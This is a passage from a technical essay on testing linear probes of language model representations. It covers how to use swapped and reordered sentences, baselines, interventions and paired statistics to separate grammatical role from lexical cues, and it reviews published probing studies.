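| Both probes read the role | 96% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| The natural-trained probe learned the wrong cue | 90% | 54% | 92% | 93% |
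| The role is missing from the representations | 88% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The two kinds of sentence have separate encodings | 96% | 50% | 50% | 94% |

In the wrong-cue case, the probe trained on reordered sentences does well on both test sets. The representations must therefore contain the role, and the other probe failed to detect it because its training sentences offered an easier cue. If the role is missing, the probe trained on reordered sentences performs at chance, though this result shows only that a probe of this type can't extract the role. If the representations encode the role separately for each kind of sentence, each probe works on the kind it was trained on and fails on the other.

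The last pattern needs a further check because the 96% on natural sentences could come partly from lexical cues. If that probe does badly on non-prototypical nouns, the model may not encode the role separately in natural sentences. The 94% could also come from a quirk of the reordered sentences, such as the comma.

Poor transfer doesn't prove that the encodings are separate, either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes this point about probes for true and false statements. For example, let *r* be 1 for subjects and −1 for objects, and suppose the vectors are (*r*, 3*r*) in natural sentences and (*r*, −3*r*) in reordered ones. A probe trained on natural sentences uses weights proportional to (1, 3). On a reordered sentence its output is *r* − 9*r* = −8*r*, which always has the wrong sign. Yet the first number gives the right answer in both kinds of sentence, and a probe trained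 on both would learn to use it.

### When the cue is reversed

Results are easier to misread if the reordered set contains only argument swaps. The words then predict the role equally well, but in reverse. A probe trained on swapped sentences can learn that people are objects and vegetables are subjects. If words alone give 88% on natural sentences, the four scores would be 88%, 12%, 12% and 88%, in the order of the table. Because both probes do well on their own kind of sentence, the representations might seem to encode the role twice, when they may not encode it at all.

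The scores of 12% suggest that the probes may be relying on words alone, because a words-only probe's accuracies on the original and swapped versions always add up to 100%. A simple check is to train a third probe on both versions together, since a words-only probe can then score only 50%.

Probes for truth have shown this kind of reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probes separated true from false affirmative statements almost perfectly but gave nearly the opposite answers on negated statements. They had probably learned to detect whether the underlying claim was true, ignoring the *not*. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled both kinds of statement. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) found that training on statements together with their opposites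 improved generalisation.

Papadimitriou and colleagues tested their swapped sentences only on probes trained on natural sentences. Those probes passed in the higher layers, so the lack of probes trained on swapped sentences matters less there than it would if they had failed.

### Valid labels and new shortcuts

The design requires reordered sentences with valid labels. If a researcher shuffled every sentence completely and kept the original labels, a words-only probe could score 88% in all four cells. The table would seem to show that the model robustly encodes grammatical role, even though many of the shuffled sentences would have no subject.

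A probe can learn a new shortcut even when its labels are valid. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, ran into this problem with whole systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They took systems that did poorly on various difficult test sets and trained them further on a few examples from each set. In one set, the second sentence of each pair ended with "and false is not true". One system needed only 100 examples to close over 90% of the gap between its accuracy on that set and on the original data, and it kept its accuracy on the original data. Further training hardly helped with misspelled words.

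Training on 100 examples from a set about numbers closed the whole gap, but accuracy on the original data dropped substantially. Three simple rules were enough to get over 80% of the number set right, so the system had probably not learned arithmetic. Likewise, if a probe trained on reordered sentences succeeds only on reordered sentences, it could have learned how the researcher built them. Liu and colleagues also note that their method needs fairly balanced labels, since otherwise a system can learn to give the most common label.

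A probe trained on both kinds of sentence might learn to distinguish them and apply a different rule to each. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) raised this concern about classifiers trained on original and edited texts, and found that BERT could tell original reviews from edited ones 77.3% of the time. A role probe could use the rule "people are subjects, unless the sentence seems odd". Given one number for personhood and another for oddness, a probe with a hidden layer can fit that rule, but a linear probe can't, because the effect of one number depends on the other.

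### Reordering as the label

Researchers can train a probe to predict whether a sentence was reordered instead of predicting a noun's role. This label is available even for a full shuffle, and if every sentence appears in both versions, a words-only probe scores 50%. But such a probe doesn't have to identify the subject, since it could detect the shuffle in "chopped the the onion chef" just from the repeated *the*.

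Taktasheva and colleagues compared original and reordered sentences without training a probe. They built nine datasets of 10,000 pairs each, one for every combination of three languages (English, Swedish and Russian) and three reorderings. The first reordering changed the word order within a single phrase, as in "He did not go school to yesterday". The second rotated clauses, and the third shuffled all the words. They tested a multilingual BERT and the encoder of M-BART, a multilingual model pretrained to restore shuffled text.

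They built a dependency tree from each attention head by linking words with strong attention between them, then measured how far UUAS fell after the reordering. UUAS changed little when they altered phrases or clauses, but fell clearly when they shuffled all the words. In one Swedish example with an altered phrase, a head in multilingual BERT recovered 86% of the links both before and after. In a fully shuffled English example, the same head's score fell by 33 points. A second method, which measures how much hiding one word affects the prediction of another, gave broadly similar results.

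These small losses are weak evidence that the models are insensitive to mild reorderings. The overall scores for trees built from attention ranged from 20% to 42%, so they had little room to fall. Moving a phrase or clause also leaves most words next to the same words as before. When the researchers replaced the models' position vectors with random numbers or zeros, the scores hardly changed, which suggests that the trees depended little on word order. The models did respond to the reorderings by giving sentences lower probability the more severely their order had changed.

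The results also differed by language. More attention heads were insensitive to the reorderings in Russian than in English or Swedish. In Swedish, M-BART's trees were often better after the reordering than before it, which would be strange if the score measured how well the model understood the sentence.

### Transfer from one anomaly to another

Wu and Ettinger (2021), in *Variation and generality in encoding of syntactic anomaly information in sentence embeddings*, did train probes to detect altered sentences. They made four kinds of alteration, here applied to "A man wearing a yellow scarf rides a bike":

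- **Modifier and noun:** "a scarf yellow"
- **Verb and object:** "a bike rides" at the end of the sentence
- **Subject and object nouns:** "A bike wearing a yellow scarf rides a man"
- **Agreement:** "ride" instead of "rides"

For each kind, they trained a probe with one hidden layer on 71,000 sentences, half of them altered. They kept both versions of a sentence in the same part of the data, so the probe was never trained on one version and tested on the other. They represented each sentence as a single vector, which for BERT and RoBERTa was the average of the last-layer word vectors. They also tested three older sentence encoders, including GenSen, a recurrent network trained on several tasks.

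They then tested each probe on the alterations it had not been trained on. A probe that detects only misplaced adjectives should fail on disagreeing verbs, whereas one that detects a general sign of error should succeed on both. The "other" columns below give the best score from training on any one of the other three alterations, calculated from the published differences:

| Alteration in the test | Bag of words | GenSen, same | GenSen, other | BERT, same | BERT, other |
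|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifier and noun | 50.0% | 80.1% | 57.3% | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| Verb and object | 50.0% | 87.8% | 58.2% | 93.6% | 84.5% |
| Subject and object nouns | 50.0% | 62.3% | 53.2% | 81.2% | 72.5% |
| Agreement | 56.5% | 74.7% | 53.3% | 87.5% | 70.3% |

The bag-of-words baseline shows that lexical cues alone can't reveal the three reorderings. GenSen nearly matched BERT on misplaced modifiers, but its probes transferred poorly. BERT's probes lost only about 9 points on the reorderings and kept about three quarters of their margin over chance. Training on all three other alterations at once, with the same total number of sentences, changed BERT's scores by less than a point.

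RoBERTa also transferred well. Wu and Ettinger concluded that BERT and RoBERTa encode a general notion of syntactic oddity, along with cues specific to each alteration.

To see what the probes had learned, the researchers applied them to 10,000 unaltered sentences. The three BERT probes trained on reorderings wrongly flagged 2.6% to 4.9% of these. All three flagged 7.3% of the sentences that at least one of them flagged. If their errors were independent, this overlap would be about 0.05%, so the probes evidently share some criterion. Many of the sentences flagged by all three were unusual, such as "From inside that pyramid seventy centuries look out at us", which all three RoBERTa probes flagged.

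That criterion need not be grammatical. Unusual sentences are also improbable, and Wu and Ettinger acknowledged that their tests don't fully separate the two. Position cues also contributed. When they removed function words such as *the*, accuracy on the reorderings fell substantially for BERT and RoBERTa, but much of it remained, so the probes could detect many reorderings from the rough order of the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

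### A probe for grammaticality

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained a probe on artificial errors and tested it on real grammatical contrasts. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books, and altered about a third in each of three ways:

- **Insertion:** add one to five random words
- **Deletion:** remove one to five words
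- **Local shuffle:** put five neighbouring tokens in random order

The shuffle turned "It was jolly of you to make up your mind to come" into "It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come". Sentences too short to alter were dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 classified 6.28% of 5,000 altered sentences as acceptable, so a few of the labels were probably wrong.

The probe was a logistic regression on the vector of the last token, usually the final punctuation mark. Each of six models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, had its own probe. Each probe used the layer that worked best on held-out artificial errors, in most cases a middle layer.

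As a baseline, they used the probability each model gave the sentence, adjusted for length. They compared the probes with this baseline using AUC, the chance that a random acceptable sentence scores higher than a random unacceptable one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On CoLA, a collection of sentences with acceptability judgments from linguists, the probes' AUC was about 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.63 to 0.69 for probability. On BLiMP, a benchmark of paired sentences such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", the probes scored the acceptable sentence higher in 80% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% to 80% for probability.

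Wang and colleagues also applied the English-trained probes to other languages. The table gives AUC for the smallest model and the largest:

| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, probe | Llama 3.2 1B, probability | Gemma 2 9B, probe | Gemma 2 9B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Russian | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
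| Japanese | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

A probe that had only memorised English words should fail in Chinese, so Gemma's scores suggest that its probe learned something more general. Llama's scores are too close to 0.5 to support a firm conclusion. The Swedish result is less impressive than it looks, because that benchmark's bad sentences have a word deleted or two adjacent words swapped, much like the probe's training data. Contrary to the general pattern, probability beat the probe at choosing between paired Dutch sentences in all four models tested.

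The probes did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones when both were grammatical, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". One would hope for this from a grammar probe. If the probes had mainly learned to detect strange combinations of meanings, they should have done well here.

### Separating the shuffle from the other alterations

Of the three alterations, only shuffling keeps the words the same. Insertion adds words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so most of them are rare. One altered sentence reads "They had to Krenz do it", which a probe could flag without using word order. Deletion leaves subtler lexical cues, such as a lack of function words. A words-only probe that caught every insertion and deletion but performed at chance on the shuffles would still score about 83% overall.

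Wang and colleagues always combined the three alterations and did not report separate scores, so we can't tell how much the shuffled sentences contributed to the probe's success on human judgments or in other languages.

However, another of their experiments shows that probes can detect the shuffles from the vectors. They trained a second set of probes on BLiMP and tested them on the artificial errors. For all six models, these probes scored the original sentence higher than the altered one in 99% of pairs. Shuffled pairs made up roughly a third of the total, so even if every mistake involved one, the probes must have got well over 90% of them right. A words-only probe would give both sentences in a shuffled pair the same score.

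The probes might still be detecting unlikely neighbouring words instead of grammar. Wang and colleagues found only modest correlations between probe scores and sentence probability, from 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* tested this explanation more directly by training probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability should then have failed on new sentences, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the 25 models.

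That study used an even simpler probe, which subtracts the average vector of the ungrammatical sentences from that of the grammatical ones and classifies a new sentence by whether its vector points along or against this difference. Probes trained on plausible sentences were on average only 1.1 points less accurate on implausible ones. They did somewhat better when the training and test sets shared more words, but this explained only a small part of their accuracy. The main test sentences contained many kinds of grammatical error, so these controls don't isolate the effect of reordering either.

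To isolate the effect of training on reordered sentences, researchers could train a separate probe on each of Wang and colleagues' three alterations, using equal numbers of sentences, and test each probe on all three alterations and on BLiMP. If the probe trained only on shuffled sentences matched the probe trained on all three alterations on BLiMP, lexical cues from inserted and deleted words would not be needed to explain the transfer. If it did much worse, the combined probe's success would depend at least partly on the other two alterations.

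## Interpreting a drop or a pass

Suppose a role probe labels 95% of the nouns correctly in ordinary sentences and 70% in swapped ones. The 25-point drop could be due to the probe, the language model or the test sentences, and we can't identify the cause from accuracy alone. If the probe had scored 95% on both, we would still need to find out what information it was using. The possible explanations often predict different errors, so researchers can rule some out by examining the probe's errors.

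### Explanations for a drop

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The probe relied on the words | See whether its wrong labels are the ones that the words suggest |
| The model failed to analyse the odd sentence | Test odd sentences whose words favour neither noun as the subject |
| The model encoded the roles in directions that the probe never learned | Train another probe on reordered sentences as well |
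| The model represented a more plausible reading | Ask the model who did what, and compare its answers with the probe's labels |
| The label was invalid | Have people label the sentences |

A probe that relied on lexical cues should still label *chef* as the subject after the swap. Its errors should be most common on nouns whose static embeddings strongly suggest their original role, and rare on nouns like *lawyer* that fit either role. If it errs as often on nouns like *lawyer* as on nouns like *onion*, lexical cues are a poor explanation for the errors.

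Testing reversible sentences is not enough to show whether oddness made the model fail, because these sentences contain neither the misleading words nor the oddness. "The onion chased the shallot" is odd, but its words alone don't suggest which vegetable did the chasing. Researchers can check whether the probe gives *onion* the higher probability of being the subject, then swap the nouns and repeat the test. If the probe passes both tests but fails on "The onion chopped the chef", oddness alone is probably not the problem.

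A probe is likely to lose some accuracy on a new kind of sentence, even if the model encodes the property in much the same way. The probes in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* carried over from one grammatical phenomenon to another, but they were more accurate on the phenomenon they were trained on than on the others. The average gap was 14% when they read the model's activations at the critical part of the sentence and 7% when they read them at the end. A small drop on reordered sentences may therefore mean only that the best direction for the probe has shifted a little.

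A model may also read "The cocktail blended the bartender" as if the bartender had blended the cocktail. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested seven models released in 2024 and 2025 on such sentences by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" In some trials they inserted sums between the words and told the model either to ignore the sums or to solve them.

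In four of the six constructions, GPT-4o was less accurate on implausible sentences when it had to solve the sums than in the other two conditions. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%. The other four models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, generally did worse when the sums were present, whether or not they had to solve them. When the right answer was that the implausible event had happened, the models often answered that it had not.

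Emura and Sugawara analysed only constructions that a model had understood at least 80% of the time when it had no sums to solve, so the study doesn't measure how common such misreadings normally are. People make them too. The 14 participants left after exclusions got 92% of implausible sentences and 95% of plausible ones right without sums, and 75% and 82% while solving sums.

If a model has misread a sentence in this way, a probe that labels the bartender as the agent has correctly identified the model's reading, even though the label is wrong for the sentence. A words-only probe would give the same label, so the error alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations, but the model's answers can help. Suppose a model misreads 20 of 100 swapped sentences. A probe that tracks the model's reading should mislabel those 20, while a words-only probe should mislabel nearly all 100. If a probe's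 results fall between these extremes, researchers can check whether its errors coincide with the model's more often than chance would predict. They should compare sentences of similar plausibility, because the strangest ones may be hard for the probe and the model for separate reasons.

The model's answers to questions are limited evidence. Denning and colleagues chose not to ask their models questions, because a model must also understand the question, including any terms such as "agent". A wrong answer might mean only that the model misunderstood the question. A right answer doesn't show that the model assigned the roles when it first processed the sentence, since it could have worked them out after reading the question.

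Finally, a probe may disagree with a label because the label is wrong. One of the ten randomly chosen swaps that Papadimitriou and colleagues printed is "When the inches become a few plants tall and their leaves mature". In the original, *inches* gives the plants' height and is not an object of *become* in the usual sense, so labeling it an object was doubtful even before the swap.

Invalid labels can lower a good probe's score considerably. If a share *e* of the labels in a two-way task is wrong, and a probe identifies the true role with probability *a* whether or not the label is correct, its measured accuracy is

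*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With *a* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.10, this is 0.86, so the labels account for a drop of nine points. People can label a random sample to estimate *e*, preferably without seeing the probe's predictions.

### Evidence that unfamiliar sentences lower accuracy

A 2021 experiment by Sinha and colleagues helps show how much distribution shift matters. They used fine-tuning, which continues training the whole model on a task, rather than a probe on a fixed model. They fine-tuned both the normal RoBERTa and the one pretrained on fully shuffled text, using task data with the words in random order, then tested both on ordinary sentences.

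The normal model did worse than the shuffled one on three tasks: judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA), recognising paraphrases (MRPC) and deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE). Sinha and colleagues hypothesised that the normal model represents shuffled and ordinary sentences very differently, so that fine-tuning on one kind prepares it poorly for the other. The scores are consistent with this hypothesis but don't prove it.

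Their further results allow a partial test of whether the problem was the change from shuffled training sentences to ordinary test sentences. If it was, the normal model should recover when the test sentences are shuffled too. The table gives scores after fine-tuning on shuffled text. CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, where 0 is no better than guessing, and the other scores are percentages correct.

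| Task | Normal model, ordinary test | Normal model, shuffled test | Shuffled model, ordinary test | Shuffled model, shuffled test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0.0 | 1.4 | 24.5 | 22.4 |
| MRPC | 79.7 | 79.2 | 82.5 | 82.7 |
| RTE | 57.9 | 59.1 | 65.7 | 64.9 |

The normal model hardly recovers, which counts against the hypothesis as stated. It may have learned little from the shuffled training sentences because they were unlike its pretraining text. That would still be a distribution shift, but between pretraining and fine-tuning. The three tasks also have the smallest training sets in the study, so the model had few examples to adapt from. CoLA's labels are also a problem, because shuffling an acceptable sentence usually makes it unacceptable.

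MNLI, a larger task similar to RTE, provides better evidence that unfamiliarity lowers accuracy. After fine-tuning on ordinary sentences, the normal model scored 86.1% on ordinary test sentences and 68.1% on shuffled ones. Fine-tuning on shuffled sentences raised its score on shuffled test sentences to 80.0%. About two thirds of the 18-point drop therefore came from the lack of fine-tuning on shuffled sentences, not from information lost in shuffling. The same change in fine-tuning raised the shuffled model's accuracy on shuffled sentences only from 76.7% to 79.8%, as expected if it was already adapted to such text.

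These numbers may not carry over to probes, because fine-tuning can change how the model itself processes shuffled text. To test the hypothesis on a fixed model, researchers could measure the distance between its vectors for ordinary and reordered sentences, then subtract the average difference from the reordered vectors. If a probe trained on ordinary sentences then worked on reordered ones, the shift in the vectors would have caused the failure. If the probe still failed, the result would be less conclusive, because the shift could be more complicated than a difference in averages.

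### Explanations for a pass

A probe can pass a swap test by using a rule about word position, such as "the noun before the verb is the subject". Object-first sentences and passives expose many such rules, but a probe may learn a separate rule for each construction in its training data. Researchers should therefore keep some constructions for testing only, and report accuracy for each one. When Denning and colleagues did this with the fifth layer of GPT-2, their classifier did not generalize far beyond similar constructions. It was 66% accurate for pairs of sentences whose constructions differed in one respect, but 54% for pairs that differed in three.

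Animacy is another possible explanation, since a noun's vector may become more like that of a living thing when the noun is the subject. Researchers can rule this out by training and testing the probe on sentences in which both nouns refer to people.

A probe with enough capacity may compute the answer itself. This is especially likely when the probe receives the vectors of all the words in a sentence, because the words and their positions are enough to work out most of the grammar. The full parser that scored about 95% on both normal and shuffled models is an extreme case. Sinha and colleagues note that the parser's developers reported little difference in its results with and without BERT.

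Selectivity may not reveal that a probe has learned to parse, because such a probe can still be bad at memorising arbitrary labels. A better check is to give the same probe only the words' static embeddings and positions, without the language model's later processing. If it still passes the swap test, the pass is not evidence that the language model worked out the roles. A probe that reads only one noun's vector has less opportunity to parse the sentence itself, but it may still combine the noun's position with the verb's position if the vector records them separately.

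Words that appear in both training and test sentences can also inflate the score. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, guarded against this by ensuring that the words that carried the label, such as the main verbs in a test of tense, didn't appear in both sets. For swapped sentences, the two sets should not share pairs of nouns either. If each noun appears equally often in both roles, memorising single nouns doesn't help, but a probe can still memorise the vector pattern for "the doctor acts on the nurse". The effect can be large, as with the 2026 probes that scored about 98% on familiar pairs of people and 28% on a new pair.

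### Natural or artificial test sentences

Researchers disagree about whether odd sentences make a fair test. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell argue that a probe for syntax has to be tested on sentences that separate syntax from meaning. Their example is Noam Chomsky's "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but nonsensical. They think ordinary text is a reasonable test for a parser, even one that uses meaning as a shortcut, because a parser only has to do well on the sentences it will meet. But researchers use probes to make claims about what a model encodes, and those claims can be false if the probe takes the same shortcut.

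Papadimitriou and colleagues object that sentences with invented or randomly substituted words are unlike anything in the model's training data and combine words that would hardly ever occur together. A failure may then be due to the strange input. They recommend rare but natural sentences in which a noun has an unexpected role. Such sentences also show how word meaning and word order interact.

Natural sentences don't fully separate word order from lexical cues. In "The storm frightened the sailors", each noun on its own suggests the wrong role, but the three content words together suggest the right one, so a probe could pass without using word order. Such sentences are also scarce. Mahowald and colleagues had 48 among their English items, so if a probe scored 80% on them, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 11 points either way.

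Papadimitriou and colleagues used both kinds of sentence, including unnatural ones such as "A hand raises her girl." They argue, reasonably, that models should cope with such sentences because people use grammar to describe surprising and impossible things. A model that could understand only likely events would lack part of what grammar is for. This argument doesn't resolve the worry about distribution shift, but it makes failures on odd sentences worth knowing about.

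Artificial sentences don't have to be odd to separate grammar from lexical cues, because reversible ones stay plausible after a swap. Denning and colleagues preferred reversible sentences to natural text because natural text probably contains few cases that a shortcut would get wrong.

Reversible sentences can still miss a probe's reliance on words. Imagine a probe that gives a noun 2 points if it names a person and −2 if it names a thing, then adds 1 point if the noun comes before the verb and subtracts 1 if it comes after. It labels the noun with the higher total as the subject:

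| Sentence | First noun | Second noun | Probe's subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chef chopped the onion | 3 | −3 | chef (right) |
| The onion chopped the chef | −1 | 1 | chef (wrong) |
| The lawyer saved the author | 3 | 1 | lawyer (right) |
| The author saved the lawyer | 3 | 1 | author (right) |

The probe gets every reversible sentence right, even though it gives words twice as much weight as order. Reversible sentences therefore test whether a probe can use order when the words don't help, while the odd swaps test whether order outweighs the words when they conflict. Reversible sentences are a sensible place to start because success on them rules out a complete failure to detect roles. The odd swaps then show how heavily the probe depends on lexical cues, and rare natural sentences show how often that dependence causes errors in real text.

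### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect something the model doesn't use. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network can carry information its task doesn't require. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense didn't help with the task. They compared these networks with others trained on the same amount of data in mixed tenses.

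Probes recovered tense equally well whether the networks were trained on mixed data or on past-tense data. For a recurrent network that averages its word vectors, probe accuracy was 82.9% and 82.8%, respectively. The results for the number of the subject and object were similar. Much of the information came from the pretrained word embeddings the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained on the full data, probe accuracy for tense in this type of network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

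Grammar is more useful to a language model, because predicting the next word often depends on it. Models with better syntax probes should therefore do better on tests of grammar. Agarwal and colleagues looked for this relationship in 32 models, ranging from 14 million to 8 billion parameters and including GPT-2, RoBERTa and Llama 3.1.

They trained three tree probes on each model:

- **Structural probe:** estimates tree distances with a single matrix.
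- **Orthogonal structural probe:** rotates the vectors and rescales each dimension before measuring distances.
- **Head-word probe:** chooses the head of each word.

To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's input vector from its vectors in later layers. They then tested the models on BLiMP, whose 67 sets each contain 1,000 pairs of sentences, and counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each probe, they fitted a straight line that predicts a model's BLiMP accuracy from its probe score on the grammatical sentences:

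| Probe | Slope | *p*-value | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model whose probe score is 10 points higher is predicted to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The adjusted *R*² is the share of the variation between models that the line explains, with a correction that can make it negative. No probe explained more than 5%. However, the sample is only 32 models, and the *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.30 for the structural probe's slope, so a modest relationship remains possible.

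Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to estimate the GloVe distance between two words of the same class, a task that requires no syntax. Models with better vectors in general might do well on both probes and grammar tests, and the control was meant to detect this.

When Agarwal and colleagues analysed BLiMP's 13 grammatical phenomena separately, the structural and orthogonal probes predicted accuracy on only one, the agreement of words like *themselves* with the nouns they refer to, where they explained 27% and 36% of the variation. Adding the control hardly changed the regression slopes, so the general quality of the vectors is an unlikely explanation. But the control probe also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which it should have had little to do with. They therefore warned that an isolated correlation like the one for *themselves* may be spurious.

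They found little connection within individual models either. For four difficult BLiMP sets, they checked whether the structural probe found the link that mattered most, such as the one between a verb and its subject. In three of the sets, most models agreed with the probe (both succeeded or both failed) on only 40% to 60% of the pairs. Unrelated results could agree this often by chance. For example, if the probe found the link 60% of the time and the model chose correctly 50% of the time, they would agree on half the pairs (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with significantly higher tree scores on the pairs they judged correctly.

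These results make it hard to use a tree probe's score as a measure of how well a model handles grammar. But all 32 models might still use the information that the probes detect, and their BLiMP scores might differ because of vocabulary or how well they turn grammatical information into predictions. The probe scores also came from sentences in their normal order. A score for correctly labelling both versions of a swapped sentence might predict behaviour better, and the same 32 models would be good for testing this.

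### What an intervention adds

Correlations leave open whether the model would behave differently if the information changed. An intervention changes it directly. For a linear role probe, this could work as follows:

1. Run "The lawyer saved the author" through the model and take the vector *h* for *author* at one layer. The probe calculates *w*·*h* + *b* and labels the noun "subject" if the result is positive.
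2. Replace *h* with *h*′ = *h* − 2(*w*·*h* + *b*)*w* / ‖*w*‖². This reverses the sign of the probe's result and leaves everything at right angles to *w* unchanged.
3. Make the corresponding change to *lawyer*, and let the model finish its calculation.
4. Ask the model to complete "The person who was saved was the", and compare the probabilities of *author* and *lawyer* with and without the change.
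5. Repeat the test with random directions and changes of the same size.

The intervention is certain to reverse the probe's answer, so only the model's answer is informative. If the model's answer shifts from *author* to *lawyer*, and random changes don't have this effect, the model uses something along the probe's direction. This could still be a mixture of role and animacy, so researchers should also check whether the change affects how animate the model takes the noun to be. Running the intervention on swapped and object-first sentences would show whether the same direction matters there.

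A lack of effect is harder to interpret, because the model may have copied the information to other words before the chosen layer, or may store it in several places. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found that probes limited to small random subsets of a model's neurons could still judge grammaticality better than chance. Changing one direction may therefore leave enough information for the model to answer as before.

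Researchers seldom use interventions in studies of syntax. Graichen and colleagues found them in only 19% of the work they analysed. One of their examples is a 2024 study by Ferrando and Costa-Jussà, which found components of Gemma 2B that handle subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish. Shifting these components' activations for Spanish sentences towards those for English ones changed whether the model predicted a singular or a plural verb. But in a 2021 study by Tucker, Qian and Levy, described by Agarwal and colleagues, changing the information that a probe had identified affected the models' behaviour predictably in some cases, but not consistently across models and probes.

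### What to report

A study that tests a probe on reordered sentences should report accuracy separately for prototypical and non-prototypical nouns, for each reordering and for each construction. It should give the static-embedding, bag-of-words and position-only baselines on the same items, along with the score of the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. It should also state how the researchers chose the layer. They should choose it using separate data, because picking the best of 12 layers on the test sentences inflates the score.

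The original and swapped versions of a sentence share their words, so statistics should treat them as a pair. The following invented counts cover 500 pairs, and a sentence counts as correct only if the probe labels both nouns correctly:

| | Swapped version right | Swapped version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 395 | 65 |
| **Original wrong** | 5 | 35 |

Accuracy is 92% on the originals and 80% on the swaps, a drop of 12 points. Only the 70 pairs with one right answer tell us about the drop. With *b* = 65, *c* = 5 and *n* = 500, its standard error is

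√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √62.8 / 500,

or about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 15 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give a wider interval, about 8 to 16 points. The share of pairs with both versions right, 79%, is worth reporting as well.

Pairs that share nouns or come from the same template are not independent either. One solution is to resample whole groups of related sentences many times and see how much the result varies. Denning and colleagues used 5,000 resamples to obtain their intervals.

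To compare drops between two models or layers, researchers can calculate each item's drop in both and test the differences. Emura and Sugawara did this to test whether sums increased the effect of plausibility. Studies that test many layers or phenomena should also correct for the number of tests, as Agarwal and colleagues did for the 13 phenomena in BLiMP.

Publishing the probe's answer for every item would let others run the checks that the original study left out. Incomplete reporting is common in this field. Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers, only 11 of which gave results by category.

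The wording of the conclusion should match the test:

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| High accuracy on ordinary sentences only | The probe can predict the label on text of this kind |
| Above 50% over original and swapped pairs, beyond sampling error | The probe uses something that depends on word order |
| High accuracy on object-first sentences, intervening nouns and new pairs of people as well | The probe detects grammatical role, or something very close to it, in the constructions tested |
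| A drop that disappears after training on balanced reordered sentences | This kind of probe can read the role from the vectors, but the original probe did not do so reliably |
| A drop that remains after such training | This kind of probe did not find the role in these vectors with the training data available |
| The model's answers change when researchers reverse the probe's label, but not after random changes | The model uses information along the probe's direction in this task |
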